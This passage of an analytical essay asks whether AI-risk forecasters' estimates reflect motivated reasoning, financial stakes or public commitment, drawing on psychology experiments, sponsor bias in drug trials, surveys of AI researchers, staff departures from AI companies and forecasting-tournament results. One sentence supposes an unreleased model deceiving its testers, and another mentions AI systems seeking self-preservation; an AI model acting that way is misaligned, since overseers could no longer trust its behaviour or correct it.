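Little and Nunnari used the order in which people learn things to distinguish motivated reasoners from honest ones. The order doesn't affect what someone who follows Bayes' rule concludes, even if one fact changes how he interprets another. But someone who already knows which conclusion he wants can ignore unwelcome facts as he reads them. If he learns which conclusion he wants only after reading the facts, it is too late to ignore them, and he may not go back and reinterpret everything he has read.

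In their first study, 1,500 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans considered six real ballot proposals. They saw a reason for or against each proposal and learned which party's politicians had endorsed it. Little and Nunnari randomised the endorsements, which they could do without lying because politicians from both parties had supported and opposed each proposal. They also randomised whether the endorsement came before or after the reason.

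Participants behaved in ways that earlier researchers had often taken for motivated reasoning. They rated a reason about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale when it agreed with their existing view, and their own party's endorsement affected their voting intentions more than twice as much as a favourable reason did. But an honest person who thinks his party usually supports good policies would do the same. The order made no detectable difference, so the study found no sign of motivated reasoning from partisanship.

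The second study left out the parties and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information about the proposal, and others learned it afterwards. In the group that learned afterwards, people assigned to argue in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposal than people assigned to argue against it. In the group that learned beforehand, the difference was nearly 12%. Everyone had seen the same kinds of information by the end, so the extra 5 points or so came from knowing the side while reading. Memory could also produce order effects without any motive, but people always learned their side first or last, when information is easiest to remember, and the same arrangement had produced no effect in the first study.

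Little and Nunnari suggest that activists, politicians and others who spend their time arguing about politics may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. That should worry the best-known people on both sides of the AI dispute, who often read a new result knowing which side they will have to defend. It would matter less to a moderate or a pessimist who only reads the news. The effect is also known to have lasted only as long as the survey measured it, and none of the proposals concerned AI.

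### Whether skill makes the bias worse

Leading pessimists and moderates are clever and understand statistics, and a critic might think this makes them better at fooling themselves. The best-known evidence comes from experiments on "motivated numeracy" by Dan Kahan and colleagues. They asked people to interpret a table of numbers that was easy to misread. They told some people that it showed whether a skin cream worked, and others that it showed whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns reduced crime. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream. On the handgun ban, their advantage appeared mostly when the correct answer suited their politics, as if they used their skill only when the obvious answer was unwelcome.

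Later researchers failed to replicate this. In a test with similar problems, people who were better with numbers were more accurate whether the correct answer confirmed or contradicted their political views. Tappin and colleagues compared people's final beliefs about political questions with what an unbiased reasoner would have concluded from the same information. They found little evidence that analytic thinkers were more politically biased, and consistent evidence that their beliefs were closer to the unbiased answer. *Reasoning about climate change* cites work in which the apparent link between sophistication and bias disappeared once researchers accounted for people's prior beliefs about the climate. More reflective people had given those beliefs more weight when judging new information.

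The same explanation may account for some of the bias that Taber and Lodge found in their most knowledgeable students, because students who know a lot about gun control probably start with firmer views about it. Critics therefore have little basis for saying that Yudkowsky's or Carlsmith's intelligence makes his estimate less trustworthy. But neither man can cite his intelligence as a defence, because on Herd's reading expertise does not usually reduce bias either.

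### What a test on AI forecasters needs

The formula for the final odds has three unknowns: the honest prior, the motive and the Bayes factor of the new evidence. To detect the motive, a researcher has to vary it while holding the other two constant, or measure the other two before the evidence arrives.

Comparing people with different motives can show whether motive affects w only if the motives differ for reasons unrelated to what people already believe. Comparing employees of AI companies with academics fails this condition because people choose employers partly by how dangerous they think AI is. A lottery would be a better test, because if a foundation had twice as many good applicants as grants and drew the winners at random, winners and losers would have had the same beliefs on average beforehand. But the lottery would also have to change the winners' motives without giving them information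 the losers lack. Winners might spend the next year meeting AI developers and reading documents that the losers never saw, and a higher w among them could then result from what they learned.

Merola's *What Shapes Political Information Processing* reports that political scientists now mostly agree that a test of motivated reasoning must manipulate the motive experimentally, but argues that nobody has yet done so cleanly. Little and Nunnari's second study may be the easiest to adapt. A researcher could randomly assign AI forecasters to argue for a high or low w, then tell half of them their side before they read a set of safety results and the other half afterward. A difference between the two halves would show that forecasters are vulnerable to this motive, but not how much of Yudkowsky's or Bengio's present estimate comes from it.

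An unexpected event can also help. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning*, used a video about Britain's Partygate scandal that came out during a national survey. Ratings of the government fell afterward, even among supporters of the governing party. Onishi argues that partisans have less room for motivated reasoning when misconduct is severe, the evidence is clear and there is no doubt who was responsible. A serious AI accident during a survey of researchers would allow a similar comparison. But if pessimists and moderates responded differently, the comparison alone could not show whether the difference came from their motives or their priors.

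The other approach is to record what people think in advance. Recording w alone is not enough. Little and Nunnari point out that a researcher who knows someone's belief before and after the evidence still can't judge the change without knowing what the evidence should have meant. In the safety-test example, the pessimist would also have to record how far he trusts the test and, under each worldview, the chances of a clean result from a sound test and from an unsound one. If he records a trust of 75% and accepts the example's figures for those four chances, a clean result should take his w to 3.9%. If he then reports 2.2%, he has reacted less than he said he would.

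A shortfall like that could be simple caution. Hill (2017), in *Learning Together Slowly*, measured all the inputs to Bayes' rule and found that people learned about political facts as "cautious Bayesians", who move in the right direction but not far enough. The researcher would therefore also need to see how the same pessimist responds to an alarming result. A cautious person will update too little both times. A motivated pessimist will do so mainly when the news is good, and a motivated moderate mainly when it is bad. Either might also have noticed a real flaw in a test that he had not thought of when he recorded his views, so the researcher would want to see the pattern over many tests.

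People may find it easier to say how they would react to a result than to state its probability under two worldviews. Lilley and Wheaton (2024) compared people's responses to the same information presented as fact and as a hypothetical, on the theory that people have less reason to protect their beliefs from something that may not be true. Little and Nunnari report that people in the study changed their beliefs less when the information was presented as fact, especially when it was unfavourable. A researcher could ask some forecasters to imagine a clean safety test and tell others about a real one. The imaginary test would need a named developer and a full description of the method, because a forecaster who pictures an independent laboratory may honestly trust it more than a company's own report.

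Records made in advance can reveal only bias that acts later. If a wish led a pessimist to set his w at 2% in 2008, or a moderate to set his at 40%, either could record that figure today and respond to every later result exactly as he said he would. Nothing in the record would distinguish him from someone who had reached the same figure honestly.

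## Testing the charges by comparing people with different stakes

Comparing people with different interests can sometimes reveal a bias that began before their views were first recorded. If owning shares in an AI company raises the weight a person gives to benign worldviews (w), employees with shares should have a higher w on average than similar people without them. If years of public pessimism lower w, long-time public pessimists should have a lower w than people who started with the same views but did not express them publicly. These comparisons don't require guessing what any one person is thinking, but it is hard to find people who differ in their stakes and little else.

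### Drug trials and expected lifetimes

Medical researchers have made this kind of comparison successfully. Manufacturers pay for many of the studies that test their own drugs and devices, while governments and charities pay for others. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for the medical evidence network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that had compared the two groups of studies. Manufacturer-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as the others to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 manufacturer-funded ones would.

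The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard quality checks and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Any bias probably comes from choices those checks don't cover, such as comparing a company's drug with a weak dose of a rival or leaving a disappointing result unpublished.

Companies might also pay mainly for studies of drugs they have good reason to expect will work, which would produce the same gap without bias. Heres and colleagues (2006) avoided this problem by looking at trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with one another. In 90% of the sponsored trials, the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer had paid, even though two drugs cannot each be better than the other.

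AI forecasters are predicting a single future that hasn't happened yet, so nobody can catch them contradicting each other about a result in this way. But researchers have tested one motive that might affect their forecasts. The computer scientist Pattie Maes noticed that colleagues who hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers tended to predict that this would become possible around the time they turned seventy. The Maes–Garreau law is the general claim that people predict such technology will arrive just in time to save them.

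In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested whether the wish not to die biases predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. They compared the dates in 95 predictions with how long the forecasters could expect to live. If the bias were present, the dates would bunch shortly before the forecasters' expected deaths. Armstrong and Sotala found no such pattern, even though few motives are stronger. Over a third of the forecasters expected AI in roughly 15 to 25 years, and experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. Some other motive may have influenced these forecasts, since a date twenty years away is near enough to interest people but too distant for the forecaster to be proved wrong soon.

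### Surveys of companies and universities

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. On average, respondents gave an 18% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly for humanity in the long run. Those from the group of the hundred most-cited AI authors gave 8%. These authors had the most invested in the field, but they also knew the most about it, and only 29 of them answered.

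AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, has much larger samples. It published its 2024 survey results in September 2026. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), reports that the 1,580 respondents had presented papers at big AI conferences and that most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. In the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) found that 41% to 51% of respondents gave extinction-level outcomes at least a 10% chance, depending on which of three wordings they saw.

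AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports that in the 2023 round, researchers in industry and in academia both had median estimates of doom of at least 5%. If company salaries lowered estimates a great deal, industry's median should have been visibly lower. But the comparison is blunt, because people like to answer in round numbers. Two groups can share a median of 5% even if one has twice as many people who think doom likely. Grace and colleagues also found that seniority made little difference, although senior researchers have more of their lives invested in AI than students do.

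Some survey respondents had little stake in the quarrel between moderates and pessimists because they had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, or had discussed them only a few times. Their median estimate was also 5%. People who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher estimates, either because they had learned something or because worried people think about it more.

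Critics have accused the survey of bias too. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the survey's questions and also discussed its links to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy, the foundation whose influence Yudkowsky criticised, was one of the survey's two funders. AI Impacts replies that funding for such work is easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone. It also points out that its invitation did not mention risk, and that it spent much of the money paying people to respond, so that those worried about AI would not be the only ones who did.

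In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) found researchers who seem much less alarmed. In summer 2024 they asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, and only about 3% named existential risk. This is compatible with a median estimate of 5%, because someone who thinks extinction unlikely may well worry more about misinformation, which is already here. They sent 99,516 invitations and had a final sample of 4,260, a response rate of about 4%, compared with 15% for AI Impacts in 2023.

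O'Donovan and colleagues also compared employers. Researchers at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. This is what we would expect if the charge against moderates were true. They were also less likely to name environmental damage as their main worry (0%, against 2% at universities and research organisations). But they were more likely to name hype (7% against 4%), though companies have good reason to overlook it. Company researchers may also think public fears are exaggerated because they know how often the systems fail.

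Severin Field's survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found a similar split. Field asked how strongly people agreed, from 1 to 5, that others overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Academics averaged 3.27, people in industry 3.57 and safety researchers 1.57. People in industry were again slightly less worried than academics by this measure, but they were also less inclined to think that safety work wastes time or that humans can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Field's averages imply that only about fourteen of his 111 respondents worked in industry and seven in safety. With so few people, chance alone would often produce a gap of 0.3 points between industry and academia.

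The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is far too large to attribute to chance, but selection could explain all of it. Most of the safety researchers in Field's study had also taken part in a fellowship run by the programme that supported it.

Field attributes low concern to unfamiliarity with AI safety ideas. Among people who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought humans could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But worried people also have more reason to learn the vocabulary, and the correlations are modest. Familiarity with one central idea, that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, accounted for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought others overstated the risks.

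Field also randomly assigned each person one of four short passages to read, and their views barely changed. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of how years of study might change someone's views. Unfamiliarity also can't explain the disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares, who both know the arguments thoroughly.

Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting exercise that compared people whose stakes differed more sharply. Specialists in existential risk, whose careers depend on such dangers, gave a median of 4.75% for human extinction from AI by 2100. AI experts gave 3%, and superforecasters, who had no professional stake in the answer, gave 0.38%. A critic of pessimists would predict this order. But there were only 15 specialists in existential risk, and their uncertainty range overlaps almost entirely with that of the AI experts.

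All of these figures are at least two years old, and opinion has probably changed since. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future. By November 2026, more than half of the respondents to a new survey wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI (reported in Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

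### Whether companies profit from predicting doom

Some critics make the opposite charge about money, that AI companies exaggerate the danger because it is good for business. Alexander describes three versions of this claim. In one, talk of extinction is advertising, since an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of running a customer's office. In another, it draws press attention away from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. In the most popular version, the companies want governments to decide that only a few large, well-connected firms can handle something so dangerous, and to ban their competitors.

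Alexander thinks all three are clearly false. He argues first that experts without company ties are just as worried, citing the 2024 survey along with Hinton and Bengio, who both began warning the public in 2023. He slightly overstates their independence, because Hinton worked at Google until he resigned that year. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried, even though he would have a financial reason to warn of doom if doing so were good for business.

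Alexander gives no comparable survey figures for company staff, but the surveys by O'Donovan and colleagues and by Field provide some. If companies had taught their researchers to play up the danger, those researchers should be less likely than academics to think people worry too much. In both surveys, company researchers were more likely to think so, though only slightly in Field's.

His second argument is about timing. On 27 October 2013 Dario Amodei took part in a discussion with Yudkowsky and others about how to deal with the risk of superintelligence, the record of which runs to 62 pages. Amodei did not work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he worked mainly on safety and hoped competing organisations could be made to cooperate. That year he also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who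 suggested that a coalition of AI laboratories might prevent a catastrophic arms race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

This is good evidence that Amodei did not invent his fears to sell Claude, because he had the fears before he had that motive. A critic could still make the weaker claim that he believes what he says but says it more loudly when it helps Anthropic. Coxon's report that executives sound calmer in the press than in private counts against even that claim. In the same post, which Zeteo reproduced, Coxon wrote that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt".

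The claim about banning competitors is harder to dismiss completely. Fortune reports that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among those who signed the July 2026 request for government tools to pace AI. Even if every signer was sincere, rules that these companies helped write could suit them better than a newcomer. Alexander's third argument is that anyone plotting this would be incredibly foolish, since a company that issues these warnings is inviting governments to restrict it.

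Alexander does not set out to test whether moderates give benign worldviews too much weight, and his evidence can't show whether they do. With the earlier example's risks of 5% and 95% on the two worldviews, anyone whose w is 94% or lower has a p(doom) of at least 10% and counts among his worried experts. The dispute is over the difference between, say, a moderate's w of 80% and a pessimist's w of 2%, and he counts both people as worried.

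His evidence about timing has the same limit. Amodei's estimate of 10–25% implies a w between 78% and 94%. A pessimist can agree that Amodei was sincerely afraid in 2013 and still suspect that he would say 60% today if he had never founded a company. Testing that suspicion would require knowing what probability he would have given in 2013, when he had no such stake.

### People who left and people who stayed

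The people who gave up money offer more detailed evidence, because one can ask whether their beliefs changed before or after their stakes did. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, which Alexander says could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI later dropped the demand and let former staff keep shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo had researched AI risk before he joined the company, so he was already concerned about it before he had shares, and he remained concerned while he held them. He did lose faith in OpenAI itself while he worked there.

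His exact estimate is harder to date. Soon after resigning, he told the *New York Times* that there was a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. According to Alexander, he now puts the chance of AI killing everyone, a narrower and worse outcome, at about 80%. If the two figures are comparable, the increase came after he had given up his job and founded a non-profit that warns about AI. But AI also advanced a great deal in the two years between the estimates, so his new role may have had no effect on the increase.

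Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. By his own account, he left because the companies were gambling with people's lives, so he was alarmed while he still had a strong financial reason not to be. His views when he took his first job are less clear, because he left no public record like the one Carlsmith made before joining Anthropic. He may have been worried all along and eventually run out of patience, or changed his mind because of what he saw.

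Joe Benton (2026) explained his departure in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, about two weeks after leaving. He wrote that humanity may not survive the transition to AI systems smarter than any person, and that competition leads every leading company to spend too little on safety. Again, the belief seems to have come before his stake changed. But when he wrote this, Benton was about to join METR, an organisation that assesses the safety of AI companies' systems, and he argued for independent assessments. He may have been drawn to METR because he already supported them, or he may have begun to adopt his next employer's views.

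Evan Hubinger, Benton's former manager at Anthropic, still worked there when he responded to Coxon's resignation by putting the chance of extinction above 10%. Benton vouches for his sincerity and says he had been working on the problem for almost a decade, since long before anyone could make money from language models. His concern therefore predates his stake, but his estimate doesn't show whether the stake then reduced it, because "above 10%" could mean 12% or 60%.

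Others who stayed have given widely varying estimates. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Klainerman cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the chance at 70% within three years if governments do not regulate AI and companies do not slow down together. Williams's figure would be high even for someone who had resigned. People who work at AI companies can therefore give high estimates, though working there might still lower the average.

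The people who resigned cannot show how financial stakes affect employees' views of AI risk on average, because they were already alarmed when they gave up their money. An employee whose shares had persuaded him that all would be well would have stayed, and would have had no reason to write an essay about it.

### Selection, inside information and new loyalties

Selection can create a large difference between groups even if stakes have no effect on anyone's views. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees who own shares, but the shares don't influence their estimates of p(doom). The estimates are spread evenly between 5% and 55%, and everyone above 50% resigns. The 100 who leave average 52.5% and the 900 who stay average 27.5%. An outsider who saw this 25-point gap might wrongly conclude that owning shares makes people complacent.

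Selection can also hide a real effect. Suppose working at an AI company lowers people's risk estimates by 10 points, but the company recruits people whose estimates were already 10 points higher than the average academic's. Its staff will then give the same average estimate as the academics. This is quite possible at Anthropic, which has attracted many people who were already worried about AI. So similar medians in industry and academia are only weak evidence that money has no effect.

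Interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) suggest that both selection and inside information matter. Participants at the leading companies said that "deep believers" often leave universities for these companies, and that people inside have watched one sceptical argument after another turn out false as the systems improved. One participant described scepticism as "a cultural thing in academia". More sceptical participants said that the companies answer to investors and so have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do.

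These interviews concerned how far AI could automate AI research, and someone who expects such automation soon may be hopeful or terrified. Inside information could therefore move w in either direction. An employee might raise w after seeing how well a new training method works, or lower it after seeing an unreleased model deceive its testers. Either way, an outsider would see only that someone with shares disagreed with someone without them.

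Former employees also acquire new loyalties. They may find their friends and next jobs among people who admire them for leaving. Coxon's first posts drew more than 24 million views, and it would be embarrassing to tell an audience of that size six months later that he had overreacted. Some of the pressures that critics see in Yudkowsky's life could therefore begin to affect a former moderate within weeks. The same problem complicates Bengio's admission of motivated reasoning.

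People can change their risk estimates without any change in their stakes. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021. Five years later, in September 2026, he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). AI had improved enormously in the meantime. Someone who resigned that same month and raised his estimate might have done so for the same reasons as Christiano, whatever happened to his shares.

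### Following the same people over time

A better study would follow the same people from before their stakes change until some years afterwards. Researchers would recruit doctoral students and others who were about to apply for jobs at AI companies, universities and safety organisations. At the start and every six months afterwards, each person would state w and the risk of catastrophe on each worldview, for a fixed definition of catastrophe and a fixed period. Their answers would have to be confidential, because someone at Anthropic might otherwise report what their manager wants to hear.

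The researchers would then compare changes in w instead of levels. If people who joined companies raised w from 60% to 70%, while similar people who stayed at universities raised it from 60% to 64%, the job would be associated with 6 extra points. This comparison removes the effects of different starting points and of news that moved everyone equally. It would not correct for people who were already growing more hopeful before they took company jobs, so the study would need several rounds of answers before anyone changed jobs.

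Money and inside information would still arrive together for most new employees. To separate them, the study should include people who have only one of the two:

| | Owns shares in an AI company | Owns none |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its unreleased work | Company researchers | Independent evaluators with inside access |
| Does not see it | Former employees who kept their shares | University researchers |

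If w rose as much among the evaluators as among the company researchers, information or friendly contact with the staff would be a better explanation than owning shares. If w stayed high among former employees who still owned shares but fell among those who had sold them, money would look more important. But people choose whether to sell, and those who expect disaster may sell first. Layoffs would help with this problem, because a company that closes a whole team ends people's jobs and future shares regardless of what they think about extinction.

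The study would have to be fairly large. If individual changes in w typically varied by about 15 points, detecting an average effect of 5 points with 80% reliability would take roughly 140 people who joined companies and 140 who did not. A 5-point effect would be far too small to explain the gap between a w of 40% and one of 2%, but a study of that size could easily detect a larger effect.

Very few people become professional pessimists, so testing the charge against them requires a different design. Researchers could find people who already have low estimates of w and are willing to publish them, then invite a random half to publish them under their own names. Both halves would later read the same hopeful evidence. If those who had published changed their estimates less, public commitment would be the likely reason, since the invitations were random. To be fair to both sides, the researchers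 should run the same experiment on moderates, using alarming evidence.

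## Testing the charges against outcomes and changes of mind

A study that followed people from job to job would take years, but many forecasters have already recorded dated predictions about AI, and events have settled some of them. If a group's wishes bias its forecasts, most of its errors should be in the direction it wishes. If a person weighs evidence honestly, nobody should be able to predict which way their estimate will move next.

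### Which way forecasters erred

Someone who wants AI to stay manageable has a motive to underestimate how quickly it gains new abilities, and someone with a taste for drama has a motive to overestimate it. Honest forecasters' mistakes should include both overestimates and underestimates over many unrelated questions.

The largest record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. AI experts in the tournament thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as superforecasters did. The 169 participants had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much.

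By 2025, events had answered 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
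| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four questions, and the less worried group was further off. A wish for comfort would produce this pattern. But forecasting closed a month before ChatGPT came out, and language models improved faster than almost anyone expected. That surprise alone could explain all four errors, so they may not be independent.

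Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting too much progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts were also further off about how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

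The Institute also split the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the settled questions and compared what each group believed about the risks up to 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these beliefs were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The results don't suggest that worried people generally exaggerate or that unworried people are generally complacent, since either tendency should have lowered their scores. But the scores combine questions about AI, nuclear weapons and carbon capture, and they don't reflect the direction of an error, so a forecaster who always guessed too high could score the same as one who always guessed too low.

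A later survey, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, scored 421 volunteers on their forecasts of where AI would stand at the end of 2025. They were recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter. Three quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that machines able to outdo humans at every task would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. If these volunteers were drawn to catastrophic predictions, they should have overestimated AI progress.

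The forecasters overshot on a coding test, where their median forecast was 88% and the best system scored 81%. On a very hard mathematics test they were almost exactly right, forecasting 40% against a result of 40.7%. They undershot on computer use (60% against 73%) and on cybersecurity (62% against 82%). They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high", which it did. They also expected the annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, about half the real figure of $30.4 billion.

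The worried group's clearest overestimate was its prediction that 2% of Americans would call computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem. The actual figure was about 0.6%. Perhaps people who worry about AI expect others to share their concern sooner than others do. The group's other errors included both overestimates and underestimates, with more underestimates than people drawn to dramatic outcomes would make. But the group included anyone above 10%, so it probably contained many more moderates than pessimists.

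### Why near-term accuracy barely tests the weight

The tournament's AI results favour the experts' forecasts of AI progress, but they don't show that the worried side is right about risk. Each result in the table was between 2.2 and 3.7 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, their combined Bayes factor would be about 65 in the experts' favour. They are far from independent, but even a factor of 65 would apply only to rival views about the speed of AI progress. The weight w concerns whether advanced AI will probably turn out well, and a benign worldview can include very fast progress.

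Suppose progress as fast as that of the past few years had a 40% chance under the benign worldview and a 50% chance under the catastrophic one. The Bayes factor is then only 1.25, which lowers the moderate's w from 40% to about 35% and the pessimist's from 2% to 1.6%. To justify a larger change from the same news, someone would have to explain why fast progress was unlikely in a world where AI turns out well.

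The two worldviews differ mainly over what AI systems will do once people can no longer stop them, so they can make almost the same predictions about what happens before then. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues point out that superforecasters and experts in the tournament often agreed about the near future while disagreeing about extinction. The superforecasters expected AI to win an Olympiad gold medal in 2035 and the experts in 2030, a modest difference compared with the eightfold gap in their estimates of extinction risk.

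People who agree about a test score can also disagree about what it means. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expected human-level AI around 2031. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay, has argued that it is decades away. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how far they treat benchmark scores as a measure of progress towards such a system. They could therefore both forecast next year's scores perfectly and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive.

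The speed of AI progress does matter somewhat to estimates of risk. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In May and June 2026, for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They answered separately for a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the panel's overall figures and the median forecast of four leading AI models on a similar question.

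| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Median expert, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median expert, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The median expert's figure for 2100 is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, so someone who keeps underestimating progress may also be underestimating the danger. But the rapid scenario takes the median expert only to 10%, nowhere near a pessimist's estimate. (A permanent loss of human control that killed few people would not count here.)

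The AI models have no salaries or friends to protect, and one of them matched superforecasters on the Institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. They may still be biased, because AI companies trained them and they learned from human writing, including that of alarmed people, who had more reason to write than others did. Their estimates for 2050 also vary, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

Some of the panel's other forecasts could help test the charges sooner. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, while the median expert gave 62% and the public 35%. It would be odd for superforecasters to give the highest figure if they simply wanted to see AI as harmless. The panel disagreed about what would follow. Some members expected such an event to bring in protective rules before anything much worse happened,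 and many benign worldviews depend on that prediction. If a disaster of that size comes and governments do nothing, w should fall by more than any benchmark score could lower it.

### Predictable updating

In 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, Joe Carlsmith published an essay called *Predictable updating about AI risk*. New systems had alarmed him even though he had long expected something like them, as if he had never quite believed his own arguments on a gut level. He concluded that people who can already tell they will be much more worried when they see powerful AI up close should be that worried now.

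The rule follows from probability theory. A rational person's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a woman's estimate is 10%, and she thinks next year's evidence will move it to either 30% or 5%. She must then think a move to 30% has a 20% chance, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. If she thinks that move is more likely, her current estimate is too low.

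This also limits how often large changes should happen. As Rosenberg and colleagues note, someone who puts a catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever putting it above 1%. By the same reasoning, a pessimist with a w of 2% can expect at most a 5% chance of it ever reaching 40%, while a moderate with a w of 40% can expect up to a 61% chance of it falling to 2%. An honest pessimist would therefore expect to go twenty years without raising w much, so doing so is poor evidence of bias unless the news over those years was clearly hopeful.

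A bias would show more clearly in estimates that keep moving in the same direction. Changes in a rational group's estimates should average about zero over many people and many occasions. If moderates raise their p(doom) after nearly every new model, they were too optimistic before each one. Pessimists who grow a little more certain every year, whatever happens, have been counting neutral news as bad.

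The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has begun to collect suitable data. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question twice, nine months apart. They rated how much AI will have changed society by 2040 on a scale that puts electricity, a technology of the century, at 8 and agriculture, a technology of the millennium, at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

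The superforecasters moved about twice as far, and they now expect some milestones sooner than the experts do. Their median date for AI that succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks lasting eight hours was 2028, against 2030 for the experts. This counts against the idea that people who were sceptical in 2022 cannot learn. It doesn't show that the earlier figures were biased, because all 264 people on the panel were reacting to the same nine months of news, which makes their responses closer to one observation than to 264. Further rises in survey after survey would be stronger evidence of bias. These figures also don't measure w, because a technology as important as agriculture could be wonderful or terrible.

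### Movement and uncertainty

A forecaster could pass the drift test and still be unreasonable, for example by lurching up and down with every headline. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a test for this in 2021. It compares how far a belief moves with how much uncertainty the movement removes. They measured movement by squaring each change in the probability p and adding up the squares. They measured uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule,

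expected sum of squared changes = expected fall in p(1 − p)

The proof is short. Let p₀ be today's estimate and p₁ tomorrow's. Since the average of p₁ must be p₀, the expected squared change works out as

E[(p₁ − p₀)²] = E[p₁²] − p₀²

and the expected fall in uncertainty is

p₀(1 − p₀) − E[p₁(1 − p₁)] = E[p₁²] − p₀²

The two are equal at every step, so they are equal over any number of steps. An honest person should therefore become more certain as he changes his mind. If someone keeps changing his mind by large amounts and ends up no surer than he began, he has probably been giving new information too much weight.

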